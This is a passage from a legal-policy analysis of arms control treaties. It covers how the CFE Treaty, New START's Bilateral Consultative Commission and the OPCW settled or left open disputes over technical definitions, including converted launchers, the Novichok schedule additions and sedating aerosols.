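In its statement, the Soviet Union assumed its obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty". According to the American analysis, a solution was possible only if neither government had to formally abandon its reading of Article III. A promise under the treaty itself would have implied that the naval equipment had always counted toward its limits. The drafters even described the equipment as "in the Treaty-limited categories" rather than "limited by the Treaty". The Soviet Union would report its naval holdings in as much detail as the rest, but separately, which allowed it to maintain that they were not part of its conventional armed forces.

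The pledge was still legally binding. The *Letter of Transmittal* that accompanied the treaty to the US Senate describes the Soviet and American statements of 14 June as a separate international agreement. Placing the obligations outside the treaty complicated enforcement, because a breach of the statement would not necessarily breach the treaty. In a serious case, the other parties could have claimed that extraordinary events entitled them to withdraw, but withdrawal would have been a drastic response to a few hundred extra guns. They could take smaller disputes to the Joint Consultative Group. According to the American analysis, the group could discuss the statement because its declared purpose was to promote the treaty's implementation.

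For the most part, the parties agreed on numbers and deliberately left the meaning of Article III unsettled, so most of the bargain was not an interpretation in the sense used by the International Law Commission. Section VI of the statement is harder to classify. It says that all land-based equipment in the five categories counts "irrespective of assignment", unless the statement, the treaty or the declaration on naval aircraft specifies otherwise. This is very close to the Western reading. Moscow could describe it as a new promise and Washington as what the treaty had always meant, but under both descriptions a government could no longer take a tank out of the count by assigning it to another service. The 18 civil defence vehicles now counted too, because no text exempted them.

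On the same day, the Joint Consultative Group also received a Soviet pledge that was political rather than legally binding. In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government said it would destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces by 1995, all located beyond the Urals and so outside the treaty's area. The drafters used "shall" for the binding obligations and "will" for the political ones.

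### Whether the settlement lasted

Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July 1991, less than four weeks after the conference. The other signatories had been able to press the Soviet Union by withholding ratification, which the United States could not do in its dispute over the Soviet SA-5 radar because the ABM Treaty was already in force. This form of pressure could work only once, because a state cannot withhold ratification after it has ratified.

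When Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became independent and stayed outside the treaty, Soviet equipment on their territory might no longer have counted under it. In October 1991 the Soviet Union made another legally binding statement, promising to count this equipment, and the other signatories accepted the promise in their own statements. They recorded that the arrangement would not set a precedent.

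The rule on naval equipment appears to have outlasted the Soviet Union. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine, Complying with CFE, Seeks Withdrawal of Russian Ground Forces* reported that Ukrainian officials said in 1995 that they could not eliminate the equipment of a Russian coastal defence division and a marine brigade in Crimea. Lunev considered Ukraine technically in violation because of these units. The difficulty was now that Russia controlled equipment on Ukrainian territory, and both accounts rest on the assumption that a coastal defence unit's equipment counted.

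The political pledge took longer to carry out. Its deadline had passed by May 1996, when the treaty's first review conference welcomed a new Russian statement on implementing the pledge. The conference also regretted that some parties had not met all their reduction obligations under the treaty itself.

Lunev claims that reclassification continued by another route. He says an American counterpart advised Moiseyev to transfer the disputed divisions to the interior ministry, and that the Soviet and later the Russian military adopted this approach on a large scale. He cites no source for the advice. Such transfers would not have exempted tanks or artillery from the treaty's limits, because the internal security exception in Article III does not cover them, but they could have exempted other armoured vehicles. Article XII lets each state's internal security forces hold up to 1,000 infantry fighting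 vehicles before any count towards its limits, and sets no number above which ordinary armoured personnel carriers start to count. It only requires states to ensure that these forces do not acquire more combat capability than internal security requires.

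## What did the New START commission settle, and what did it leave open?

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in Prague on 8 April 2010, let the two delegations to its Bilateral Consultative Commission rewrite parts of the treaty's supporting documents without ratification. The US–Soviet commission of 1972 never had this power. From 2011 the delegations settled many practical matters this way, but they never agreed on when a converted launcher or bomber stops counting as a nuclear weapon system, or on what makes a weapon a "new kind". Both questions affected how large each arsenal could be.

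From February 2018, New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It also limited each side to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022).

### A power to change the Protocol

New START has a short main text and a much longer Protocol. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* lists the Protocol's ten parts, the first of which contains the treaty's definitions. The commission could change the Protocol and its annexes as long as the changes did not affect "substantive rights or obligations", according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a State Department fact sheet. The delegations could also use the commission to negotiate treaty amendments,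 but those would need the US Senate's consent.

The commission could therefore reword a definition, but not in a way that brought a weapon under the treaty's limits or removed it from them. The fact sheet explains "substantive" with examples but gives no test. Under START, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, a similar commission had agreed on extra ways to confirm the size of a missile's first stage, and on letting diplomats meet inspectors at the airport. Those changes are easy to classify, but a change to the equipment that inspectors may carry is harder, because it can determine how much they find out.

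The commission could also resolve questions about compliance, agree on measures to make the treaty more effective, and decide whether the treaty applied to a new kind of strategic offensive arm. Its discussions were confidential, but its written agreements were public unless the parties decided otherwise. This was an improvement on the older commission, whose definition of "tested in an ABM mode" remained secret for decades. Outsiders still learned little about the discussions. The U.S. Department of State's *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) used two sentences to summarise the business of a session that lasted from 6 to 19 February 2013, and one of them referred only to "practical issues".

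### What the commission agreed

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, sorts the commission's documents into agreements, decisions, joint statements and supplemental documents. The clearest example of interpretation is the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Joint Statement Number 1* (2011). Under the Protocol, certain notifications had to be handed over within four hours of an inspection team's arrival at the point of entry. Arrival could reasonably mean when the team's aircraft lands or when the team reaches the terminal. In the joint statement, the delegations recorded a "mutual understanding" that the four hours start when the team reaches the airport room where its equipment will be examined. If the team later returns to the point of entry before a second inspection, the four hours start when it reaches a place the host has chosen.

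The joint statement describes how the time "should" be calculated and has no clause on entry into force, whereas the commission's agreements use "shall" and took effect on signature. The joint statement still meets the International Law Commission's criteria for a subsequent agreement, because both parties accepted a specific reading of a specific provision.

The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) was the first of eight agreements that the commissioners signed between 2012 and 2017.

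| No. | Signed | Subject | Power cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2012 | Demonstrating telemetry recordings and playback equipment | The treaty in general |
| 2 | February 2012 | How much of a missile's flight the telemetry must cover | The treaty in general |
| 3 | September 2012 | Buying each other's playback equipment | Additional measures |
| 4 | September 2012 | Checking whether stored radiation detectors have been tampered with | Additional measures |
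| 5 | February 2014 | Measuring the covers over Trident II warheads | Additional measures |
| 6 | October 2015 | The deadline for yearly talks on telemetry | Change to the Protocol |
| 7 | April 2017 | Radiation detectors used by inspectors | Change to the Protocol |
| 8 | October 2017 | Reporting dates for 2018 | Change to the Protocol |

Three of the four agreements from 2012 concerned telemetry from missile launches. Article IX provided for the parties to exchange it "by mutual agreement" and in equal amounts, which left open how much of each flight they had to share. Under Agreement 2, the shared data began when the first stage ignited and normally ended with the command to separate the dispensing mechanism, which releases the warheads, from the final stage. If the missile went out of control before then, the data ended one second later, or sooner if the signal was lost at the same time.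 Neither side therefore had to share data from later in the flight, when the warheads separate.

Each side needed equipment to read the data it received from the other. Agreement 1 required each side to demonstrate its recordings and playback equipment well enough for the other to understand what it would need, and Agreement 3 let each side buy the equipment it had seen. The annexes name one device made in St Petersburg and one made in Maryland, the latter with a keyboard, a mouse and two cables. If the commission had not dealt with such details, the right to receive data could have been of little use.

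In Agreement 5, the Bilateral Consultative Commission turned a loose phrase into a measurement. American crews kept a cover over the front of a deployed Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, while Russian inspectors counted its warheads. The inspectors needed to know that the crew had fitted the cover in the same manner as at an earlier demonstration. The commission chose to use the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor. The crew measured it twice, and the average had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark, which was 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 for the other. For the first type, an average of 25 centimetres would pass and 27 would fail, regardless of what either side suspected about the other's intentions.

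In Agreement 6 the delegations replaced a sentence of the Protocol with one that gave them until 120 days into the calendar year to discuss telemetry. A later American compliance report quotes the Protocol "as modified by BCC Agreement No. 6", so the United States treated the new wording as part of the text. Agreement 8 changed the reporting periods for 2018 so that one of them ended on 5 February, the date by which both sides had to meet the treaty's limits.

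Agreement 7 came closest to changing the treaty's substance. It changed the list of American radiation detection equipment and required inspectors to remove any of their detectors from the host country if they were found capable of measuring anything other than neutrons, probably because other kinds of radiation could reveal details of a warhead's design. The equipment was originally supposed to detect neutrons, and the restriction applied to both sides, though it arguably reduced an inspection right.

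### One launch a year

The commission also had to decide each year how many missile launches the telemetry exchange would cover. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* has an entry for every year from 2012 to 2019, each providing for data on one launch by each side in the previous year. The treaty allowed up to five a year, so over eight years the parties exchanged data on eight launches each out of a possible forty.

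The parties signed the first four annual decisions in February. After Agreement 6 they signed in April, still within the new deadline. The process was reliable, but the delegations evidently could not agree to do more than the minimum, or did not want to. They had to decide again every year because the treaty set only a maximum number of launches on which to exchange data and left the actual number to mutual agreement. If the commission did not meet, the parties still had to exchange data, but the number of launches was not set.

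### Were the converted launchers and bombers still nuclear?

Under New START, a launcher or bomber counted toward the treaty's limits until its owner eliminated or converted it by the methods in the Protocol. Conversion was attractive because the owner could keep using the rest of the platform. The United States disabled four missile tubes on each of 14 submarines, 56 in all, and the submarines kept carrying missiles in their other tubes. It also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

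On 5 February 2018, the day the limits took effect, the Russian foreign ministry said Russia could not confirm that the United States had made these 97 launchers and bombers incapable of nuclear use. It also objected that the United States had relabelled some missile silos as training silos, a category it said did not exist in the treaty. The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. If the 97 converted ones still counted, the total was 897, which was over the limit. American officials replied that the United States had followed the treaty's conversion procedures and was in compliance.

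The two governments agreed on how many launchers and bombers the United States had converted, but disagreed about how thorough a conversion had to be. A shipyard could restore some missile tubes that cannot currently launch a missile. The United States interpreted the treaty as requiring only that a converted tube be unable to launch a missile in its current state. Russia worried about how easily the changes could be reversed and wanted to be able to confirm the result for itself.

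The treaty's design gives some support to the American reading. The Congressional Research Service describes New START's conversion and elimination rules as "far less demanding" than those in START, so the parties had deliberately accepted cheaper methods. If a conversion had to be irreversible, there would also be little difference between converting a launcher and destroying it. But Russia had a reasonable case that a conversion it couldn't confirm should not change the count. The US Senate had shared this worry about Russian procedures. When it approved New START, it required the president to certify every year that conversion and elimination procedures had not led to ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose, or to list any Russian procedure that remained ambiguous.

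None of the eight agreements deals with this dispute. The commission had the technical skill to settle it, since a rule naming the parts a crew must remove is no harder to write than a rule about warhead covers. But settling it would have required the United States either to do more work on equipment it believed it had already converted properly or to count that equipment again. Russia agreed to extend the treaty in early 2021 without a settlement, which suggests that it could tolerate the disagreement. It complained about the American numbers again when it suspended the treaty two years later.

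### New types and new kinds

In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, two of which fitted New START's existing categories. Sarmat is a large intercontinental ballistic missile, a kind of weapon the treaty already limited. Avangard is a glide vehicle that spends most of its flight manoeuvring through the atmosphere rather than following a ballistic path. But Russia mounted it on an existing type of intercontinental ballistic missile, which counted under the treaty whatever it carried. Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019.

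Two other weapons fitted none of the categories: Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile launched from the ground. Both could deliver a nuclear warhead over intercontinental distances, but neither is a ballistic missile or a heavy bomber. The drafters had anticipated such cases in Article V(2), which let a party concerned about an emerging new kind of strategic offensive arm raise it in the commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019).

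The treaty had technical criteria for a new *type* of missile, including its dimensions and propellant, but it did not define a new *kind* of arm. Each government interpreted the term in its own favour. During ratification, the United States said it would not consider long-range non-nuclear weapons to be new kinds if they did not otherwise meet the treaty's definitions, which protected its plans for conventional glide weapons. Russian officials argued that Poseidon and Burevestnik fell outside the treaty because they do not reach their targets on ballistic trajectories. That argument is weak, since New START also limited heavy bombers, which do not follow ballistic trajectories either. The American test is more useful because it depends on whether the warhead is nuclear, but Russia had never accepted it.

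Even an agreed test would not by itself have brought Poseidon under the treaty's limits. Article V(2) let a party raise a question about a weapon, but did not require the other party to stop developing or deploying it during the discussion. The commission could resolve whether existing provisions applied, but it could not interpret "ballistic missile" to include Poseidon. To count Poseidon, the parties would have had to amend the treaty to add a new category with its own counting rule.

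New START was originally due to expire on 5 February 2021, which gave the United States another way to apply pressure. It could refuse to extend the treaty until the dispute was settled, much as the parties to the CFE Treaty had withheld ratification until the Soviet Union dealt with its naval tanks. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts wanted Washington to refuse unless Russia agreed to count its new systems. Others favoured extending first and negotiating afterwards, because most of the new weapons would not enter service until the late 2020s. President Biden took office about two weeks before the expiry date, and the two governments extended the treaty for five years without changing what it covered. The extension kept limits and inspections in place for the missiles that made up most of Russia's force, but it gave up the pressure the expiry date had provided.

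### The meetings stop

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The commission held its last session in October 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that November it postponed a session in Cairo shortly before the start date. The Protocol required at least two sessions a year "unless otherwise agreed", but neither the commission nor the United States could make the Russian delegation attend.

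Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024, gives the American account of what followed. Russia notified the United States of the suspension on 28 February and stopped sending data and notifications the same day. In March the United States proposed an emergency session of the commission, but Russia promptly refused because it had suspended the treaty. The United States told Russia on 14 March that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia still had to meet all its treaty obligations, including attending commission sessions.

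The commission could not discuss whether the suspension was valid, because Russia gave the suspension as its reason for not attending. In response to the Russian measures, the United States withheld its own data update as of 1 March and stopped sending notifications on 1 June. It called these steps lawful countermeasures.

Some parts of the treaty depended on the commission more than others. The limit of 1,550 warheads was in the treaty's text, and Russia kept saying that it would respect the central limits, most recently in December 2024. The *Report to Congress* assesses with high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, although it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times. Without inspections and data, the United States could not establish whether it had. By contrast, the telemetry exchange required the parties to agree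 each year on how many launches to share telemetry on. They did not discuss this in 2024, so they exchanged nothing.

A fixed default would have made the legal position clearer. If the Protocol had required data on one launch a year unless the commission chose another number, Russia would have owed a specific set of recordings even with the commission closed, though it could still have refused to hand them over. Similarly, a court or an independent secretariat could have ruled on the suspension, the converted bombers or Poseidon without a Russian delegation, but it could not have put inspectors on a Russian base. The commission's dependence on both parties helps explain why these questions went unanswered. It explains less about why Russia stopped cooperating, since Russia linked that decision to the war.

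New START expired on 5 February 2026 because its text allowed an extension of no more than five years. The commission lost its legal basis, and seven of its eight agreements ended with the treaty. The eighth was a temporary change for 2018. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to the central limits for another year if the United States did the same. A promise like that covers the totals but gives neither government a place to ask what counts towards them.

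By early 2026 there was little sign of a formal replacement for the commission. The NPT Briefing Book's *Bilateral Measures* (2026), a collection of treaty texts published that April, still lists New START first in its section on Russia and the United States. This is only slight evidence that the two governments had not agreed on a new treaty with its own commission, and it does not rule out private talks. Even if officials were talking, they no longer had a treaty whose terms they could clarify.

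## How does the OPCW change or clarify technical definitions?

Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can take a decision even when some of them object, whereas in the American and Russian commissions either delegation could leave a question unanswered by refusing to agree. OPCW members also have permanent staff and scientific advisers to help them. They have still been slow at times, taking more than twelve years to agree on how dilute certain chemicals must be before companies can stop reporting them. They moved faster after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, and agreed to add agents of that type to the convention's strictest list thirteen months after the first formal proposal.

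The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose but organises most of its inspections by list. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The lists, called schedules, determine much of what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no known uses outside weapons. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses. Part A of each schedule lists the toxic chemicals, and Part B lists their ingredients.

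### Who advises, recommends and decides

The Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, advises the Director-General but cannot adopt a definition. The Director-General heads the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, examines proposals and makes recommendations. The Conference of the States Parties, which includes all 193 member states, makes the final decisions and normally meets once a year.

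Article VIII requires the members to seek consensus on matters of substance. If the Conference cannot reach consensus, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries to help members agree. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Abstentions don't count, so if 100 members vote for or against and 60 abstain, 67 votes in favour are enough.

The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. CBW Events, which reports on chemical and biological weapons meetings, records that the Council voted in late 2018 to send a draft budget to the Conference, with 29 in favour, 3 against and 7 abstaining. The proposal would have failed with two fewer votes in favour.

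### Three routes to a changed meaning

The simplest route is for the Conference to decide what existing wording means or how to apply it. In November 2004, for example, it adopted an understanding of "captive use", which helps determine what a chemical plant must report as production or consumption. Such a decision needs no ratification and has no waiting period. It is less clear whether two-thirds of the members can decide the convention's meaning for the rest, a problem that arose with their 2021 vote on sedating aerosols.

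The other two routes change the text, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments* sets out both. A full amendment is the harder one. At least a third of the members (65 of 193) must support considering a proposal within 30 days of receiving it. A special Amendment Conference then has to adopt it by a majority of all members (97), with no votes against. Every state that voted in favour then has to ratify it. One government can therefore defeat an amendment by voting no, or delay it indefinitely by voting yes and never ratifying. Changing the definition of a chemical weapon in Article II would require this procedure.

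Administrative and technical changes to the convention's annexes go through a simplified procedure, except for changes to parts of the confidentiality annex and to the rules for challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another. All changes to the schedules use this procedure, so no government can argue that listing a particular chemical is too political to count as technical. For other annex provisions, the Council first considers whether a change is technical enough. If a member objects to the Council's recommendation, the Conference decides both whether the change qualifies and whether to adopt it, as matters of substance. Under New START, by contrast, the American and Russian delegations had to agree on what counted as "substantive".

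Unlike a government in the whaling commission, an OPCW member cannot exempt itself from a change under the simplified procedure by objecting to it. An objection only sends the proposal to the Conference, and any change the Conference approves binds every member. Judge Greenwood's argument against majority resolutions in the whaling case hardly applies here, because states accepted this procedure when they joined.

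### How long the simplified procedure takes

The Director-General has up to 60 days from receiving a proposal to evaluate its consequences. The Council has up to 90 days to recommend that the members adopt or reject it, and the members then have 90 days to object. If no member objects, the Council's recommendation stands. An approved change enters into force 180 days after the Director-General tells the members it was approved.

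The Director-General and the Council can act before their deadlines, but even if they acted at once and nobody objected, the procedure would take 270 days (90 plus 180), or about nine months. If the Council used its full 90 days, the total would be 360 days.

The second figure assumes that the Director-General's 60 days run within the Council's 90. Article XV gives the Council 90 days "after its receipt", which could also mean after it receives the Director-General's evaluation. In that case, the total could reach 420 days. In the only two cases so far that concerned the schedules, the Council acted within 90 days of the original submission. The Council can recommend a period other than 180 days, or the Conference can choose one, so an urgent change could take effect sooner. Article XV does not let them shorten the time for objections in the same way.

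### A limit for dilute chemicals

The long search for a concentration limit was about Schedule 2A chemicals. Companies often handle listed chemicals in mixtures, and the convention's Verification Annex does not require governments to declare every trace. They must declare a mixture with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical if the ease of recovering the chemical and its total weight "are deemed to pose a risk" to the convention's object and purpose. The annex refers to guidelines for judging that risk, but the drafters left the members to write them.

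OPCW members agreed on the easier concentration limits first. According to the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009), the Conference adopted limits for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3 chemicals in May 2000. The Scientific Advisory Board gave its technical views on Schedule 2A chemicals in February 2001, but the members did not agree on limits for them. In April 2008 a review conference "noted with concern" that the issue was still open and urged the Council to resume work promptly. The Conference adopted limits for Schedule 2A on 2 December 2009, almost nine years after the board gave its advice.

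The disagreement was over how much of a Schedule 2A chemical a mixture could contain before it posed a risk worth reporting. A low limit means more declarations and inspections for ordinary chemical plants, while a high limit lets a plant handle large amounts of a dangerous chemical in dilute form without reporting it. Scientists can estimate how hard it is to recover a chemical from a mixture, but governments have to decide how much paperwork to impose on industry to reduce the risk. The Conference mentioned the dangers of these chemicals and the "economic and administrative implications" of the guidelines.

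In the meantime there was no common limit, so each government had to set its own. A mixture containing 5% of a Schedule 2A chemical would have been exempt in a country with a 10% limit but declarable in one with a 1% limit. The Conference stressed the need for a uniform and non-discriminatory approach, which suggests that national practice varied and that some members thought the results were unfair to their companies.

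Under the 2009 decision, governments need not declare a mixture if a Schedule 2A chemical makes up 1% of it or less. If the share is above 1% but no more than 10%, the mixture is exempt only while the annual amount of the chemical stays below the threshold at which a site becomes subject to inspection. The convention sets that threshold at one tonne for most Schedule 2A chemicals. For example, a plant that makes 40 tonnes a year of a mixture containing 5% of such a chemical handles two tonnes of the chemical, so the exemption does not apply. If the plant made only 10 tonnes of the mixture a year, it would handle half a tonne of the chemical and the mixture would be exempt.

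Like any numerical limit, this one can be evaded. A plant making 1,000 tonnes of a 1% mixture would handle ten tonnes of the chemical and still be exempt, although recovering the chemical would mean processing a hundred times its weight in mixture.

The decision is closer to an interpretation than an amendment, because it left the annex unchanged and put numbers on the annex's phrase about risk. SALT II similarly left the US–Soviet commission to work out which future aircraft would count as heavy bombers. The OPCW's members eventually completed their task, but they set no deadline for governments to apply the result and asked only that governments do so "as soon as practicable".

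A review conference in 2013 called for fuller implementation of the limits. In July 2025, the OPCW was still asking governments, in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), whether they had put the limits into national law and, if not, whether they expected to do so in 2026. Getting factories to apply an agreed definition may therefore take longer than negotiating it.

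### Adding the Salisbury agents

Britain accused Russia of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter on 4 March 2018, but Russia denied it. British officials identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The poison was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules at the time.

Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew about Novichok agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations on the convention to protect intelligence sources and avoid advertising a new class of weapon. The gap in the schedules was therefore partly deliberate. The Scientific Advisory Board considered the agents in 2011, but Kelle (2022) writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that it had no information to confirm the published claims, so it could not fill the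 gap from public sources.

In April 2018 Guatemala asked whether the attack might lead the members to use Article XV. Two weeks later Russia suggested that the Director-General draft a change to the schedules, but only a member state can propose one. The Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board for advice, and it recommended considering whether the schedules needed changing. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed listing two families of Novichok agents.

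Russia followed in November with a package of five elements. The first two covered parts of the same two families as the rival proposal, the third added another Novichok agent, and the fourth added chemicals that the American military had once studied as weapons. The Secretariat found that the fifth did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. This was the only technical obstacle to accepting both proposals.

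| Step | US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 (day 59) | 29 January 2019 (day 60) |
| Council recommendation | Adopt: 14 January 2019 (day 90) | Reject: 25 February 2019 (day 87) |
| Objection to the recommendation | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Conference decision | Adopted, 27 November 2019 | Adopted without the fifth element, 27 November 2019 |
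| Notification | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it, then objected five days before the period for objections ended. The Council rejected the Russian package by a vote. According to *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019), a Canadian diplomat said Russia had refused to remove the disputed element, while the Russian embassy blamed "politicized causes".

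On 30 April 2019 Russia proposed talks with the three sponsors on merging the proposals. They refused and insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the fifth element, which allowed the Conference to approve both proposals by consensus. The chair adopted them with one fall of the gavel. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) called this "one decision to take two decisions". Neither side therefore had to let the other's proposal pass first.

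The voting rule probably made this compromise easier. Russia could delay the joint proposal but could not veto it, and the sponsors would have needed a two-thirds majority if consensus had failed. Both sides had also been through a divisive vote in June 2018, when the members decided to let the OPCW investigate who was responsible for chemical attacks. CBW Events noted the political harm of adopting that measure without consensus.

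The joint proposal took effect 600 days after its submission. Without the objection, it could have taken effect after about 360 days, in October 2019. Most of the delay of about eight months was spent waiting for the annual Conference. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed that members did not have to ratify the change. Some still needed to adjust their national rules. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date of entry into force for Canada, although Article XV sets one date for all members. The later date may reflect the time Canada took to change its regulations.

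### Why the agents were already banned

Novichok agents used to kill counted as chemical weapons long before their addition to the convention's schedules took effect in June 2020, because Article II covers every toxic chemical intended for that purpose. The UK government's *90th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* records that Britain told the Council in March 2019 that the Salisbury attack was "a clear violation" of the convention. Britain and Russia disagreed about who was responsible, and adding chemicals to the schedules could not have settled that.

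Listing the agents mainly created new duties to report them and accept inspections. Governments had to declare facilities that worked with them, describe planned work each year and notify the OPCW of transfers. Laboratories that made less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine did not have to declare them. Governments also did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute where Soviet scientists reportedly developed the agents. If it did so before June 2020, it would not have to declare the institute under the new requirements.

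The convention did not specify when a government had to declare a facility that was already using a newly listed chemical. In the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), the Secretariat derived a deadline from the existing rules. Governments had to declare their planned activities for 2021 by 2 October 2020, so they would have to declare the facility by then too. The Secretariat was in effect interpreting the convention, though it called the result guidance and the Conference did not vote on it.

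The new entries soon proved incomplete. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok-type agent. The OPCW found that it combined features of the newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. Three of the four new entries describe families of chemicals, and Kelle calculates that one such description can cover roughly 300 billion molecules. The other entry names a single chemical, so a small variation can fall outside it.

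Costanzi and Koblentz had already recommended listing the rest of that chemical's family and several others. This would help officials who need a list to know what to declare or inspect, but Kelle doubted that any list could be complete. He recommended that the members also reaffirm the general-purpose criterion and make clear that it applies beyond wars between states, so that nobody could treat an agent's absence from the schedules as permission to use it for assassination. He argued that they could do this in a declaration, without amending the convention.

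## Did the 2021 OPCW vote on sedating aerosols interpret the treaty or amend it?

In December 2021 OPCW members adopted a Conference decision on how the general-purpose criterion applies to aerosols that security forces use in policing to sedate people. These aerosols contain chemicals that act mainly on the central nervous system (CNS-acting chemicals), such as anaesthetics and strong painkillers. The decision's sponsors said it only stated what the Chemical Weapons Convention already meant. China, Iran, Russia and Syria said it changed the convention, which a Conference vote could not do.

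### How wide is "law enforcement"?

Under Article II, a chemical is toxic if it can cause death, permanent harm or temporary incapacitation, so a sedative qualifies. Whether it is also a weapon depends on the general-purpose criterion. One permitted purpose, under Article II(9)(d), is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", but the convention does not define law enforcement.

The convention clearly allows police to use riot control agents such as CS, a tear gas. It defines these as chemicals not listed in its schedules whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. On a narrow reading of Article II(9)(d), police may use no other toxic chemical as a weapon. On a wide reading, the word "including" shows that law enforcement covers more than riot control, so police may use other toxic chemicals if the types and quantities are consistent with law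 enforcement.

The wide reading fits the word "including" better, but the narrow reading prevents a government from stockpiling incapacitating chemicals by assigning them to the police. The Soviet Union tried a similar tactic when it assigned tanks to the navy to keep them out of the CFE Treaty.

### From the Moscow theatre to a draft decision

The question became urgent in October 2002, when Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and stormed the building. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the chemical. Because the security forces were ending a crime on Russian territory, Russia could rely on the law enforcement exception, and other governments had no agreed interpretation of the treaty to cite against it.

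Other countries had looked at similar chemicals. The Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use of* (2021) cites a 2000 Pennsylvania State University study that assessed 32 sedatives, anaesthetics and other drugs as possible "calmatives". In 2006 an international commission on weapons of mass destruction warned that some governments wanted a "more flexible interpretation" of the convention's rules on incapacitating chemicals, even for use in war. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which quotes the commission, names the United States and Russia as the governments most interested in such weapons for law enforcement.

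Switzerland formally raised the issue at the OPCW's review conference in 2008, and Australia became another leading advocate in 2014. In 2015, 23 states asked all members to declare their positions. The campaign concentrated on aerosols because their dose is hard to control. An anaesthetist gives one patient a measured amount and watches their breathing, but nobody can do this for a room full of people. According to a joint paper published by the OPCW (2018), exposure depends on both concentration and time, and a sedated person may be unable to leave. Someone who breathes the same concentration for twenty minutes instead of five takes in roughly four times as much.

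The Scientific Advisory Board reached a similar view in its April 2018 report. It found that CNS-acting chemicals do not meet the definition of a riot control agent and can have "a very low safety margin" as aerosols. It considered the technical discussion exhausted and saw no value in returning to the subject. The board did not recommend a ban, as the Russian Federation later stressed, but governments were responsible for deciding how much risk the words "law enforcement" allow, as they had been for the concentration limits for Schedule 2A chemicals.

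The sponsors submitted a draft decision to the Executive Council in October 2019 and revised it at least six times. Support grew slowly. Slides by Dando (2020) list nine states, including Britain, Germany and Brazil, that had backed action in 2017 but did not support the draft in October 2020. Eight of them voted for it in December 2021, and the ninth, Ecuador, did not vote.

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

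The final text is the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). The legal argument is in its preamble, which recalls that Article II covers temporary incapacitation and that the types and quantities of a chemical must be consistent with any permitted purpose. The preamble also cites the board's safety findings, including that police use of such aerosols had caused permanent harm and death.

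In paragraph 1 the Conference "decides" that the aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The two verbs leave unclear whether the Conference was exercising its own authority or recording an understanding shared by the treaty's parties. But if spraying a sedative cannot count as law enforcement, a government that holds the chemical for this use loses the law enforcement exception in Article II, and the chemical is a weapon.

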